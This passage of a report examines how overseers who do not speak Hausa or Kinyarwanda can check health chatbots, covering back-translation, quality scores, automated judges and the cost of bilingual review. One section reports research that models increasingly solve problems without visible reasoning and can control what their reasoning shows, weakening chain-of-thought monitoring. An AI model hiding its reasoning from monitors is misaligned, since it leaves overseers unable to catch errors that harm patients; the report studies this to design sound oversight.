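But the same method gave professional translations only 0.92 to 0.94, while those by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.987. It seems more likely that the score favours literal translations, which are easier to translate back, than that the model translates better than the professionals. A professional who rewords a sentence to help patients follow it would then lose marks. Each score also covers a whole document, so a missing "not" would barely change it.

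Back-translation seems less useful for finding individual errors. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested it on 3,000 passages translated into English from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. The passages were chosen to include many errors. A reviewer who read the 20% that back-translation ranked worst would find 67% of the major errors, though about three-quarters of the passages she read would contain none. A simpler score that didn't use back-translation found 71%, mostly the same ones.

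A more basic problem with quality estimation is that the scoring software must also be able to process the language. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) compared automatic scores with ratings by speakers of Hausa and Fongbe, a language of Benin with about 2.3 million speakers. One of the scores was COMET, which is related to COMET-QE but also uses a reference translation. For Fongbe, COMET gave the highest score to the small model Qwen2.5-7B, whose translations were so bad by most other measures that the researchers did not ask anyone to rate them. COMET relies on a language model that was not trained on Fongbe, and the researchers found that this model represented almost all Fongbe sentences as nearly identical. It did much the same with Hausa, which it had been trained on. Every automatic score ranked Claude Sonnet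 4 first for Hausa, but the speakers preferred GPT-4o Mini. They rated only 50 sentences, so a larger sample might not show the same preference.

Other developers have found similar contradictions. *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM* (2026) reports that quality estimation rated its machine-made African-language translations as highly as human ones, but scores based on reference translations suggested that quality was still lower than for European and Asian languages. *SSA-COMET* (2025) presents scoring software built for African languages, but it performs poorly in Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, because its underlying model was not trained on that language. Developers can also ask a general language model for a score, an option that *Domain-Specific Quality Estimation for Machine Translation in Low-Resource Scenarios* (2026) examines for languages with few rated translations to train on. Whichever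 software a Hausa service uses, its overseers should see evidence that the scores agree with Hausa speakers' ratings of health messages before they show the scores to a clinician.

### When there is no English original

The physicians and the English-speaking volunteers could all read the text that the software had translated, but an auditor who does not know Hausa cannot read the answers a chatbot writes directly in that language.

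Suppose the Hausa reply tells the woman with the headache and blurred vision to rest, and to go to the hospital if the pain has not gone by morning. The software mistranslates this as "Go to the hospital, even if the pain has gone by morning," and the auditor approves it. If she translates that sentence back into Hausa, she gets a second Hausa text that she can't read either. AskQE has no English original from which to generate questions. Ki and colleagues acknowledge that, for people who can read only the translation, back-translation would no longer be suitable and the question table would need a new design. They leave both to future studies.

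Quality estimation can still be used here, at least in principle. The software can score the Hausa reply against its English translation, and a high score would mean that the auditor can trust the translation and concentrate on judging the medical content. This makes it the most useful of the three aids for this task, although its reliability in Hausa is also the most in doubt.

She could also ask two unrelated systems to translate the reply and compare the results. If one translation reads "even if the pain has gone" and the other reads "if the pain has not gone", a bilingual reviewer should see the message. Agreement between the translations is weaker evidence that they are correct than it may seem, because both systems may have learned Hausa from the same few sources.

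A more radical solution is to design the system so that an English original exists. The model writes its reply in English, software translates it into Hausa, and the log keeps both. The auditor can then use every aid the physicians had. But every reply needs an extra translation, and models translate into Hausa less well than out of it, so the programme may make its answers somewhat worse to make them easier to check. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how good the translation is and whether anyone will read the log.

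No redesign helps with the patient's message, because she will always write or speak in her own language. The auditor must rely on a second translation or a quality score to spot mistakes in its translation.

### Reading the model's reasoning in English

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text may be in English even when the conversation is not. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) notes that developers train most reasoning models to reason in English and that they usually reason best in it. An auditor who cannot read a Hausa exchange might therefore be able to read how the model arrived at its reply. For the woman with the headache, the reasoning might be "34 weeks pregnant, severe headache, cannot see clearly, possible pre-eclampsia, send her to hospital."

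The model's reasoning would be most useful for finding questions it misunderstood. If the reasoning mentions normal eyesight and a separate translation of the woman's message mentions blurred vision, one of the two is wrong and somebody should listen to the recording. The reasoning is less useful for checking the reply, because the model can reason correctly in English and then phrase the Hausa badly, or reach one conclusion and write another. *Beg to Differ* (2025) found that accuracy fell from 80% in high-resource languages to 70% in low-resource ones, while agreement between the reasoning and the answer fell disproportionately.

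Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, offer some evidence that reading a model's reasoning is useful. They gave four small models the same multiple-choice questions, some of them on medicine, in eight languages, and then tampered with the models' reasoning, for example by replacing one word with its opposite. If a model's confidence in its answer dropped, the answer had depended on the reasoning. On knowledge questions, this happened for 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba, probably because a model that can retrieve the fact directly in English has to work the answer out in Yoruba. The researchers conclude that reasoning may be most informative in the languages where people check it least.

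That result is promising but has several limitations. Only 35% of the models' Yoruba responses were valid, compared with 97% in English, so the result describes only a minority of the Yoruba responses. All four models had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the best current systems. They also wrote their reasoning in the language of the question, so an auditor who couldn't read Yoruba would have needed that translated too.

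The larger difficulty is that visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable record of what a model does. The UK AI Security Institute tested frontier models before release and found that many of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening, some of them faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, December 2026). Researchers at OpenAI found that better basic training makes models more capable of solving problems without writing out any reasoning, and that later stages of training can increase models' control over what their reasoning shows (Wang, Low and colleagues, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, November 2026). They expect this kind of monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

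Both groups are mainly worried about AI agents that do something undesirable during long tasks. A health chatbot has no obvious reason to conceal that it misread a symptom, but an auditor could face a similar problem. A strong model might recognise pre-eclampsia, or fail to, without writing down any steps, which would leave the auditor nothing in the log to check. A programme that built its oversight around English reasoning could lose that oversight with the next model upgrade. Reading the reasoning makes sense as an extra source of warnings, but the other checks are still needed when the log contains none.

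### An experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment would test English-speaking clinicians under the conditions a real auditor faces. Researchers would collect health questions people had sent in Hausa, including voice messages, and have a current model answer them in Hausa. Several Hausa-speaking clinicians would independently label each exchange, marking critical errors and noting whether the model had misinterpreted the question, given wrong advice or worded good advice badly.

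The researchers would then randomly assign other clinicians, who know no Hausa, to three groups. One would see a single English translation of each exchange, another would see two independent translations and a quality score, and the third would get the model's English reasoning as well. Hausa-speaking clinicians would read the originals under the same time limit to provide a realistic baseline, since bilingual reviewers also miss errors. To test the alternative design, the researchers could put the same questions to a version of the system that drafts in English, and show reviewers the draft and a back-translation of the Hausa.

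Every group should be allowed to refer the same share of exchanges for further review, say one in five. Otherwise a group could look best just by referring more exchanges. The main result would be the share of all critical errors that each group referred. For part of the trial, only a few exchanges in a hundred should contain a critical error, to test whether reviewers stay alert when nearly everything they read is fine.

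The number of different errors matters as much as the number of reviewers. The physicians' results on harmful translations come from nine sentences and the Spanish results from ten unsafe ones, so a single very obvious or very subtle example could shift the outcome by about ten percentage points. A hundred distinct critical errors would be a reasonable minimum. A good model may make so few that researchers have to plant some, in which case they should report the planted and natural errors separately.

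If clinicians who don't speak Hausa caught nearly as many critical errors as the Hausa speakers did, a programme could have them read the logs first and refer only some exchanges to its bilingual staff. If they caught six in ten, as the volunteers did for Spanish using back-translation, their approval of a log would be weak evidence that it was free of critical errors unless a Hausa speaker had also read a sample of what they approved.

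## Whether another language model can do the judging

An automated judge can process the Hausa text that an English-speaking auditor cannot read, and it can grade a whole day's messages for far less than clinicians would cost. But its grades are useful only if they agree with those of clinicians who know the language, and researchers have seldom tested this agreement in low-resource languages.

### How a judge works

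Setting up a judge mostly means writing a prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 health studies, of which 132 relied on prompting and only 10 trained the judge further. The prompt contains the patient's question, the answer, and a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a description of what earns each score. It may also include an expert's reference answer or extracts from a guideline. The judge returns a score, usually with a short justification.

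The judge in *HealMed*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, receives a question in the patient's language, a reference answer that medical experts have checked, and the answer to grade. It gives the answer separate scores from 1 to 5 for completeness, consistency with the reference answer, agreement with medical consensus, clinical appropriateness and safety. It also flags answers that are in the wrong language, misuse medical terms, are too garbled to follow or do not suit the patient's circumstances. It writes its justifications in English, so an overseer who does not read Zulu can see why a Zulu answer got a 2.

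The overall score is the average of the five scores, so it can hide a dangerous answer. A reply with one potentially fatal sentence might get 1 for safety and 4 for everything else. Its average would be 3.4, which looks mediocre rather than alarming, so overseers should check the safety score separately.

A judge can also compare two answers and pick the better one. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists known biases, including a preference for the answer that comes first, for longer answers, and for answers from the judge's own model family. Developers can address the order bias by running each comparison in both orders. Family preference is harder to rule out. In HealMed, GPT-5.5 scored GPT-5.4, a model from the same family, well above Google's Gemini 3 Flash, although Gemini was more accurate on three of the four sets of multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.4 may write better long answers, but a second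 judge from another company would have been a useful check.

### How matching averages can mislead

Suppose a Hausa-speaking clinician and an automated judge grade the same 100 replies. Each marks ten as dangerous, but only two replies are on both lists. They agree on those two and on the 82 that both passed, so their raw agreement is 84%. Yet the judge has passed eight of the ten replies the clinician considered dangerous.

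Kappa is a measure of agreement beyond chance. Two graders who each marked 10 replies at random would agree about 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa compares the improvement on chance with the largest improvement possible:

κ = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement) = (0.84 - 0.82) / (1 - 0.82) ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Li and colleagues cite a study in which raw agreement was 0.80 but kappa was only 0.59.

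Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. If the clinician gives three replies 2, 3 and 4 points and the judge gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1, although the judge scores every reply one point too high. If the judge gives them 4, 3 and 2, the averages are identical but the correlation is -1.

A judge can have a high kappa and still fail on rare cases. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians and a panel of three judges labelled 95 simulated emergency consultations. The panel's kappa with each physician was about 0.95 on whether the model had given in to the patient. But one physician labelled 5% of the conversations as avoidance and the other labelled 11%, while the panel never used that label. An overseer worried about missed emergencies therefore needs to know the judge's recall, which is the share of dangerous replies it catches.

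### Samiksha: judges and speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes Samiksha, a test the researchers built with five Indian civil-society organisations working in health. The organisations advised on what people ask and what makes a good answer. Fifteen native speakers of Hindi, Kannada or Malayalam then wrote 810 questions. One question was what a family should do when the older women say to breastfeed straight after birth but the hospital doctors prevent it.

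Three language models answered the questions in 2025. A group of 23 native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated each answer "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. Two automated judges, GPT-4o and the Indian model Sarvam-M, did the same.

The two judges' scores correlated about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with the human ratings. Each judge's scores therefore account for less than 2% of the variation in the human ratings. The judges gave nearly all answers close to full marks, while human raters distinguished more between them. Agreement with people was weakest on helpfulness, where Sarvam-M's correlation was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

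The raters were not clinicians and judged accuracy by whether the information seemed trustworthy, so the result cannot show that the judges were wrong about the medicine. Some of the gap may also be noise, since people rate less consistently than software. But these raters resemble the people who would use such a chatbot, and the judges' scores barely predicted which answers the raters found helpful.

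The judges did better at ranking the models. Their average scores put the three in broadly the same order as people's scores did, with Llama 3.1 last. In comparisons between pairs of answers, judges and people still put Llama last, but people preferred Qwen3 to Sarvam-M, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M. Sarvam-M, as a judge, preferred Qwen3 to itself. A developer relying on GPT-4o's comparisons would have rejected Llama, the weakest model, but chosen Sarvam-M over Qwen3, which people preferred.

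Model judges may be particularly poor at assessing wording. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared them with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. The correlation was 0.46 for grammar but only 0.16 for correctness of language, and the second figure could be due to chance. Wording errors are also the ones an English-speaking overseer can do least about.

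### HealMed: better agreement in Thai than in Japanese

HealMed contains 1,000 items in each of nine languages: English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Zulu. On the items with fixed answers, the average accuracy of 14 models was 6 percentage points lower in Thai than in English, 15 lower in Swahili and 29 lower in Zulu. The drop was much smaller for the five best commercial models. Each one's average across Thai, Swahili and Zulu was within 6 points of its average in the better-resourced languages, while the open model Qwen2.5-72B fell by 27.

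To check how well GPT-5.5 grades answers to open questions, the researchers had medical experts score 45 of the answers it had graded in each of three languages. The last column of the table gives a concordance coefficient. Like a correlation, it has a maximum of 1, but it normally also falls when one grader is consistently stricter than the other.

| Language | Experts' average | Judge's average | Scores within one point | Concordance |
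|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 3.84 | 3.85 | 96% | 0.77 |
| Chinese | 4.36 | 3.92 | 89% | 0.56 |
| Japanese | 4.68 | 3.93 | 64% | 0.11 |

The judge's agreement with the experts was not lowest in Thai, even though Thai has the least digital text of the languages compared. The average scores may explain why. The judge's average hardly changed between languages, while the experts' rose from 3.84 in Thai to 4.68 in Japanese. Scores that high leave little variation for a judge to match, which lowers the coefficient. In one Japanese case, chosen because the size of the disagreement was typical, the expert gave an answer about DNA sequencing methods 4.6, and the judge gave it 3.8 because it lacked detail, a reason unrelated to understanding Japanese.

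The low figure for Japanese may therefore reflect how generously the experts marked more than how well the judge handles Japanese. Different experts might have produced a different order of languages. Different questions might have too, since each language had only 15. A programme that wants to use a judge in Hausa has to test it in Hausa. It cannot assume that the judge will work because it works in Thai, or that it will fail because Hausa has less text. At least two clinicians have to grade separately, because with only one the programme could not tell a poor judge from an unusually lenient clinician.

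The researchers did not compare the judge with experts in Swahili or Zulu, where the models did worst. The judge scored 47% of Swahili answers and 60% of Zulu answers below 3 out of 5, compared with 10% of English answers. The models were almost certainly worse in these languages, since their accuracy on the fixed-answer questions also fell sharply, but it is less certain how much worse their open answers were. The judge also flagged problems with medical terms in half of the Swahili answers, and a Swahili-speaking doctor might have flagged far fewer, or more.

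### How often researchers skip the check

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) examined 33 papers that used language models as judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with people or with known correct answers in at least one language. Two papers tested only whether the judge was consistent, and eight reported no check. Three of those eight used judges on low-resource languages, including Nepali, Swahili and Yoruba.

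"At least one language" may mean only English. One team built a judge of conversations in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English, where a suitable set of ratings already existed. The review also describes a study in which GPT-4 judged answers in nine languages. When people disagreed about an answer, GPT-4 tended to choose the higher score, especially in low-resource languages and those not written in the Latin alphabet. A health service would prefer a judge that erred toward lower scores.

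Consistency is easier to test because the test needs no human ratings. Researchers give a judge the same content in several languages and see whether its verdict changes. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) did this in 25 languages, and the average kappa was about 0.3, according to the review. The best result, for GPT-4o on one set of texts, was 0.54. But a judge can be consistently wrong, as *When Languages Disagree* (2026) points out.

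Small changes to the prompt can also shift a judge's scores considerably. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, tried nine ways of prompting four freely available judges in 27 languages. Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised the average score Google's Gemma 3 gave the same texts by 0.83 points out of 5 and lowered Aya Expanse's average by 0.32. In Hausa, Gemma's average rose by 1.19 and Aya's fell by 1.56. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated instructions, so clumsy wording may explain part of these shifts.

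The judges agreed moderately on which prompts produced higher scores for translations in high-resource languages (rank correlation 0.46), but showed almost no agreement in low-resource languages (0.04). How well a prompt works for one judge in English therefore does not reliably predict how well it will work for another in Hausa.

Four language models judged translations involving African languages. When they translated each text into English before grading it, as an English-speaking overseer might want, their grades had correlations with human ratings of only 0.24 to 0.33. Telling them they were experienced professional translators raised the correlations to between 0.37 and 0.42. None of the texts was about health, and the four judges are older than the best current models, which may be less sensitive to such changes in the prompt.

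### The case for using judges anyway

Clinicians do not always agree with one another, so a judge should not be expected to agree with them perfectly. In a study by Jaiswal and colleagues, two people sorted remarks from Indian medical conversations into categories. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.71 in English, 0.68 in Hindi and 0.72 in Telugu. GPT-5.1's agreement with their combined labels was only slightly lower in Hindi (0.81) and Telugu (0.80) than in English (0.85). However, the study covered only ten conversations per language, and sorting remarks is a much narrower task than grading medical advice.

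*PatientAgentBench* (2026) compared a panel of language model judges with clinicians in scoring chatbots for patients. One score was for triage, which is how well the chatbot decided what care a patient needed and how soon. The panel came within one point of a clinician's triage score 84% of the time, while clinicians came that close to one another 70% of the time. When the panel differed from the clinicians, it was usually stricter.

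Other model judges have been too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four language models and two clinicians judged whether 50 answers showed appropriate uncertainty. All four models passed more answers than the stricter clinician did. A programme therefore cannot apply the same leniency correction to every judge.

Across the health studies that Li and colleagues could compare, the median agreement with experts was 0.83, the median kappa 0.78 and the median correlation 0.69. Each median comes from only 10 to 13 studies, and developers with disappointing results may have been less likely to publish them. In one of the studies, agreement was 0.83 when the judge had to match any one expert, but 0.51 when it had to match the majority. In another, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when checking medical concepts, but only 0.24 when checking concepts the researchers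 had altered. That drop is worrying for oversight, because the judge's main task is to notice when something is wrong.

Judges are more reliable when developers use them to compare two versions of a system. If a judge scores all Hausa answers half a point too high, both versions gain equally and the better one still scores higher. *MATRI* describes an Indian maternal-health assistant whose developers used such comparisons and calibrated them against clinicians' ratings. The method fails when the versions differ in something the judge cannot detect, for instance if one writes natural Hausa and the other translates English word for word.

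Giving the judge local guidelines ought to help, because a judge trained mostly on American and European text might mark down advice that correctly follows Nigerian practice. There is little evidence on how much this helps. Only 6 of the 134 health studies had the judge look up outside material such as guidelines or patient records. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* warns that judges sometimes ignore the references they are given and rely on what they learned in training. Guidelines are worth including, but a programme should test whether they improve the verdicts.

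### When the judge and the model make the same mistake

A local phrase for blurred vision that misleads the chatbot may mislead the judge too, and the service's safety scores then stay high however often patients use the phrase. To detect this problem, the judge's accuracy has to be measured on the messages the chatbot misunderstood, because its overall accuracy does not reveal it. Suppose a chatbot misunderstands 100 emergencies in a year and its judge misunderstands one message in ten. If the two made their mistakes independently, the judge would understand about 90 of those emergencies and could catch the bad replies. If they had trouble with the same phrases, the judge might catch almost none of the 100, while still understanding nine in ten messages overall.

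The risk is greatest when the judge and the model it scores come from the same family. Li and colleagues note that a GPT judge may give high scores to GPT-written text whose errors neither model can recognise. Choosing a judge from another company should help, but how much is uncertain. The Samiksha judges came from an American and an Indian company and still agreed with each other more than with speakers of the languages. Adding more judges may not solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that when Williams and colleagues combined several judges into a jury, agreement with clinicians improved only slightly.

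A more promising remedy is to give the judge information that the chatbot did not have, such as a list of local expressions for symptoms compiled by health workers. But once the list exists, the developers should give it to the chatbot too. That prevents the known mistakes, but the judge then has no extra information, and the remaining mistakes involve expressions that nobody has listed. To find those, someone who speaks the language has to read messages that both the chatbot and the judge treated as routine.

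### What a judge should have to prove

Some tests can rule out a bad judge with little effort. BabelJudge starts with a good answer, damages it in one of five ways, and checks whether the judge prefers the original regardless of which answer comes first. The original is better by design, so nobody has to grade the answers. A judge fails if it does not rate "go to the hospital now" as better advice than "go to the hospital next week" when both are in Hausa.

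*mamabench and mamaretrieval* (2026) includes 6,853 verdicts by physicians on whether answers about maternal, newborn, child and reproductive health met specific criteria. Developers can run a judge on the same answers and compare its verdicts with the physicians'. Close agreement would show that the judge can apply medical criteria much as physicians do, but a programme would still need to test the judge in its patients' language. Testing a judge on answers with deliberately inserted errors has a similar limitation, because a chatbot's own errors may be subtler.

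The decisive test compares the judge's scores with clinicians' grades on real messages and replies from the service, one language at a time. At least two clinicians who speak the language grade independently, without seeing the judge's scores. The researchers then compare the results for each criterion separately. *AI Consilium* recommends separate comparisons because a judge whose scores match physicians' on completeness may not match them on safety.

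The test also needs many critical errors. If a judge catches 9 out of 10, its true recall could be from about 60% to 98%. If it catches 90 out of 100, the range narrows to about 83% to 95%. Collecting 100 errors may take months, and the clinicians need to look beyond the replies that the judge has flagged, because those leave out the mistakes that the judge and the chatbot share.

How accurate the judge must be depends on how it is used. To compare two versions of a chatbot, it may only need to pick the version clinicians prefer most of the time. If it only decides which replies a bilingual reviewer reads first, moderate recall is useful, as long as the reviewer also reads a random sample of the rest. Before a programme leaves unflagged replies unread, it should show that the judge catches critical errors at least as reliably as a second clinician would in every language the programme serves.

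Checking random samples of the replies a judge passes is a slow way to tell whether the judge is still working. Suppose 1,000 replies contain 20 critical errors, and the judge catches 16 of them while also flagging 98 harmless replies. Bilingual reviewers then read 114 replies instead of 1,000, and four critical errors remain among the other 886. If the reviewers check a random 100 of those, they will probably find no critical errors, but that result would also be compatible with as many as 25 among the 886. The programme would need to combine samples from many weeks to get a precise estimate, and to start again whenever it changed the judge, the prompt or the chatbot.

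## What review by people who speak the language takes and costs

All of these checks still depend on someone who reads the patients' language, even if that person checks only a sample. The best figures on how many such people a programme needs, and what it has to pay them, come from Rwanda. Rutunda and colleagues' study of questions from community health workers, published in *Nature Health* in February 2026, gives the fee for every job in the study.

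### From 7,143 recordings to 506 graded questions

In December 2024 the researchers trained 101 community health workers from four districts to describe a case in a set order, from the patient's symptoms to what the worker had done and wanted to ask. Over three weeks the workers recorded 7,143 questions in Kinyarwanda on their phones, and software transcribed them. Six bilingual nurses listened to the recordings and rejected 1,534 for reasons such as being inaudible or leaving out information a clinician would need, which left 5,609. Eight linguists corrected the transcripts and the English translations, and two senior linguists rechecked a tenth of each colleague's work.

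General practitioners and senior nurses then wrote answers to 5,422 of the questions. Before answering, they had to summarise each question in their own words to show they understood it. Five language models answered the same questions.

| Job | People | Pay per question |
|---|---|---|
| Screen and sort the recordings | 6 nurses | $0.48 |
| Correct the transcript and translation | 8 linguists | $1.13 |
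| Write an answer | 6 senior nurses | $3.80 |
| Write an answer | 14 general practitioners | $5.43 |
| Grade the answers | 6 senior doctors | $9.17 |

The six doctors graded a random sample of 524 questions, working in two teams of three. In each team, two doctors independently scored six answers to every question, five from models and one from a clinician, and the third acted as supervisor. The two scorers gave each answer 1 to 5 points on 11 measures, including medical accuracy, omissions, likelihood of harm and fit with local conditions. When their scores differed by more than one point, they met to discuss them. They could not agree on 18 questions, which the researchers dropped, leaving 401 in English and 105 in Kinyarwanda.

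In English, Gemini-2-Flash averaged 4.56, GPT-4o 4.53 and o3-mini 4.49. DeepSeek R1 averaged 4.16 and the medical model Meditron-70B 3.99. The general practitioners scored 0.38 to 1.10 points lower than Gemini, depending on the measure. They did fairly well at leaving out irrelevant material (4.02) but poorly at including everything important (3.38). Both they and the nurses scored lowest on family planning.

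Meditron produced nothing usable in Kinyarwanda. The other four models scored an average of 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda than in English. Even a drop this small could include some much worse answers, since the average would fall by the same amount if 19 answers in 20 were as good as in English and the twentieth dropped from 5 points to 2.

The models also had an easier task than they would have in a live service. The workers had instructions to record in a quiet place, the nurses had removed unclear questions, and the linguists had corrected the transcripts before the models were given them. The 0.15 points therefore exclude any loss from speech recognition errors. Rutunda and colleagues also caution that each test was a single question and answer, and that a good answer does not help if the health worker ignores it.

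Dropping the 18 disputed questions made sense for comparing models. A programme looking for dangerous answers should examine such cases first, since an answer that two doctors cannot agree on may well be one that a health worker should not act on alone.

A later study in Rwanda, described in PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers*, is closer to real use. A phone records the health worker's conversation with the patient, and a language model reads the transcript and advises on diagnosis, treatment and referral. An expert panel helps with the evaluation, so this study also needs skilled reviewers.

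### Whether the linguists accepted too much

For the first 2,784 questions, the linguists corrected English translations from a tool made by Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan technology company that helped run the study. They left 586 (21%) unchanged. The team then switched to GPT-4o, and the linguists left 2,711 of about 2,825 translations (96%) unchanged.

Much of this difference must be real. Digital Umuganda also organised the linguists' work, so any favouritism would have helped the older tool. But the linguists earned a fixed fee per question, and the quickest way to earn it was to leave the text unchanged. GPT-4o also writes fluent English even when it gets the meaning wrong, which gives a tired reviewer little reason to go back to the recording. The senior linguists who rechecked a tenth of the work could have missed the same errors.

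A translation can contain many errors even when reviewers change little. In *HealMed*, two medical experts reviewed every machine translation in eight languages. The Swahili translations received the lowest marks for accuracy and completeness, yet reviewers changed only 1.8% of the words. The German translations received higher marks, but reviewers changed 12.1% of the words, partly to repair formatting. Different people reviewed each language, and some people edit more than others. *Beyond Human-Only* (2024) found that human editors changed human translations less than machine translations, and suggests that editors may overlook errors in text with familiar patterns. Editors may now be similarly lenient with the latest machine translations.

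Reviewers can miss a lot even in their own working language. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 American primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately, and 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. That suggests a physician caught roughly one error in three. Even so, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

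Other reviewers have done much better. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians who check notes of their own consultations remember what was said, which probably helps. A reviewer reading a stranger's exchange with a chatbot has no such memory. *For the record* also reports that omissions are especially hard to spot.

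The way a programme words the task also matters. In *Fluent but not fail-safe* (Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues, 2026), eight German radiologists each checked English machine translations of the same 30 German radiology reports, scoring each translation's quality from 1 to 5 and correcting any wording they thought wrong. Their scores barely agreed (0.078 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Eighteen of the 30 translations received a rating of poor or unusable from at least one radiologist, but only eight received one from two or more.

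Their corrected texts were much more alike. This is partly because all eight started with the same draft and left most of it alone, but they also often corrected the same mistakes. One was the translation of the German "Mehrsklerosierung", an increase in bone density, as "multiple sclerosis". A programme should therefore ask reviewers to mark and correct errors. Developers can also see from a correction what they need to fix, which they can't see from a score alone.

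### Correcting a machine's draft

Correcting a machine translation can be faster than translating from scratch, and the result can be as good. In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation*, Brewster, Tse and colleagues compared three ways of translating 20 sets of instructions, averaging 75 words each, from a children's hospital in Boston into six languages. GPT-4o translated them alone, professional linguists translated them without help, and other professionals corrected GPT-4o's drafts. Linguists, clinicians and family caregivers then rated the translations without knowing how each was produced.

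Correcting a draft took 7.1 minutes on average, compared with 16.8 minutes for translating from scratch. Raters preferred the corrected version 46.5% of the time and the fully human one 28.4% of the time. In Armenian, translations by GPT-4o alone scored 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, those by professionals scored 3.6, and corrected drafts scored 3.9.

However, correction saved little or no time in Armenian. It took 11.2 minutes, compared with 13.0 for translating from scratch, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4o's Somali drafts were also among the worst, but the linguists spent only 3.9 minutes correcting each one, compared with 21 for a new translation. The corrected Somali texts scored below the professional translations for fluency and for preserving the information in the original, though not for overall quality.

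One explanation is that whoever corrected the Somali drafts left too many errors in, while the Armenian corrector took the time that bad drafts need. The study was not designed to test this, and the difference may only reflect the habits of a few linguists. Still, if raters dislike the machine's drafts in some language and correctors finish them very quickly, a programme could treat that as a warning sign and should have someone recheck the corrected texts.

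CHCF reports a larger time saving at Children's Hospital Los Angeles, where interpreters used to spend up to two hours translating the papers for each discharge and now spend 5 to 10 minutes correcting drafts. These translations are into Spanish, for which machine translation works best. The GPT-4o results for Armenian suggest that a clinic should not expect a similar saving in a low-resource language.

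Correction makes most sense for text that many patients will read. Seven minutes is little time to spend correcting a standard reminder about iron tablets that 10,000 women will receive, but spending that long on every chatbot reply would overwhelm any programme serving that many women.

### Where the $13 million comes from

Rutunda and colleagues' estimate of the cost of grading a national service can be reconstructed as follows. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers. If each asked one question every working day, and graders received a tenth of the study's $9.17 fee per question, grading would cost about $55,000 a day (60,000 × $0.917), or $13.2 million over 240 working days. The scenario is plausible, since L'Initiative's *AI-CHW Rwanda* describes a planned AI platform for all 60,000 workers.

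The $9.17 fee appears to have covered one question with all six of its answers, or about $1.53 per answer. So $0.92, a tenth of the fee, is only 40% less than the doctors earned for grading one answer. At $1.53 per answer, the annual bill would be $22 million, and having two doctors grade each answer, as in the study, would double it.

Routine oversight needs less detail, though. A reviewer who only decides whether an answer could cause harm will be faster than one who scores it on 11 measures. If nurses could do this for $0.48 an answer, the amount they earned for screening a recording, the bill would fall to about $7 million a year. Either way, review would cost far more than the model's answers in Kinyarwanda, which cost less than half a cent each, or about $63,000 a year for the whole country.

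Finding enough reviewers would be even harder. If reading an exchange took as long as correcting one of Brewster and colleagues' short texts, 60,000 exchanges a day would require nearly 900 full-time reviewers. Few health ministries would take that many bilingual clinicians away from patients to do this work.

### What a sample can find

A programme does not have to read everything to find out whether something is going wrong. Suppose a share *p* of all answers contains a critical error, and a reviewer notices a share *s* of the critical errors she reads. The chance that any one randomly chosen answer leads her to report an error is then *p* × *s*. The chance that she reports nothing after reading *n* answers is (1 - *ps*) multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 95% chance of at least one report, that figure has to fall to 5%, which gives

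n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 - ps)

If one answer in a hundred contains a critical error, a reviewer who catches every such error has to read 299 answers, and one who catches half has to read 598. The table assumes the full cost of $9.17 per answer, which is generous for one reviewer and leaves some room for training and supervision. It also includes the catch rate of about a third from Biro and colleagues' experiment.

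| Answers with a critical error | Errors the reviewer catches | Answers to read | Cost, one language | Cost, ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 299 | $2,700 | $27,000 |
| 1% | Half | 598 | $5,500 | $55,000 |
| 1% | A third | 898 | $8,200 | $82,000 |
| 0.1% | All | 2,995 | $27,500 | $275,000 |
| 0.1% | Half | 5,990 | $55,000 | $549,000 |
| 0.1% | A third | 8,986 | $82,400 | $824,000 |

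A country with one main language could afford the reviews in the first few rows. Reading 598 Kinyarwanda answers every month would cost about $66,000 a year, or 0.5% of the estimated cost of reading every answer. At seven minutes an answer, it would take one reviewer about 70 hours a month.

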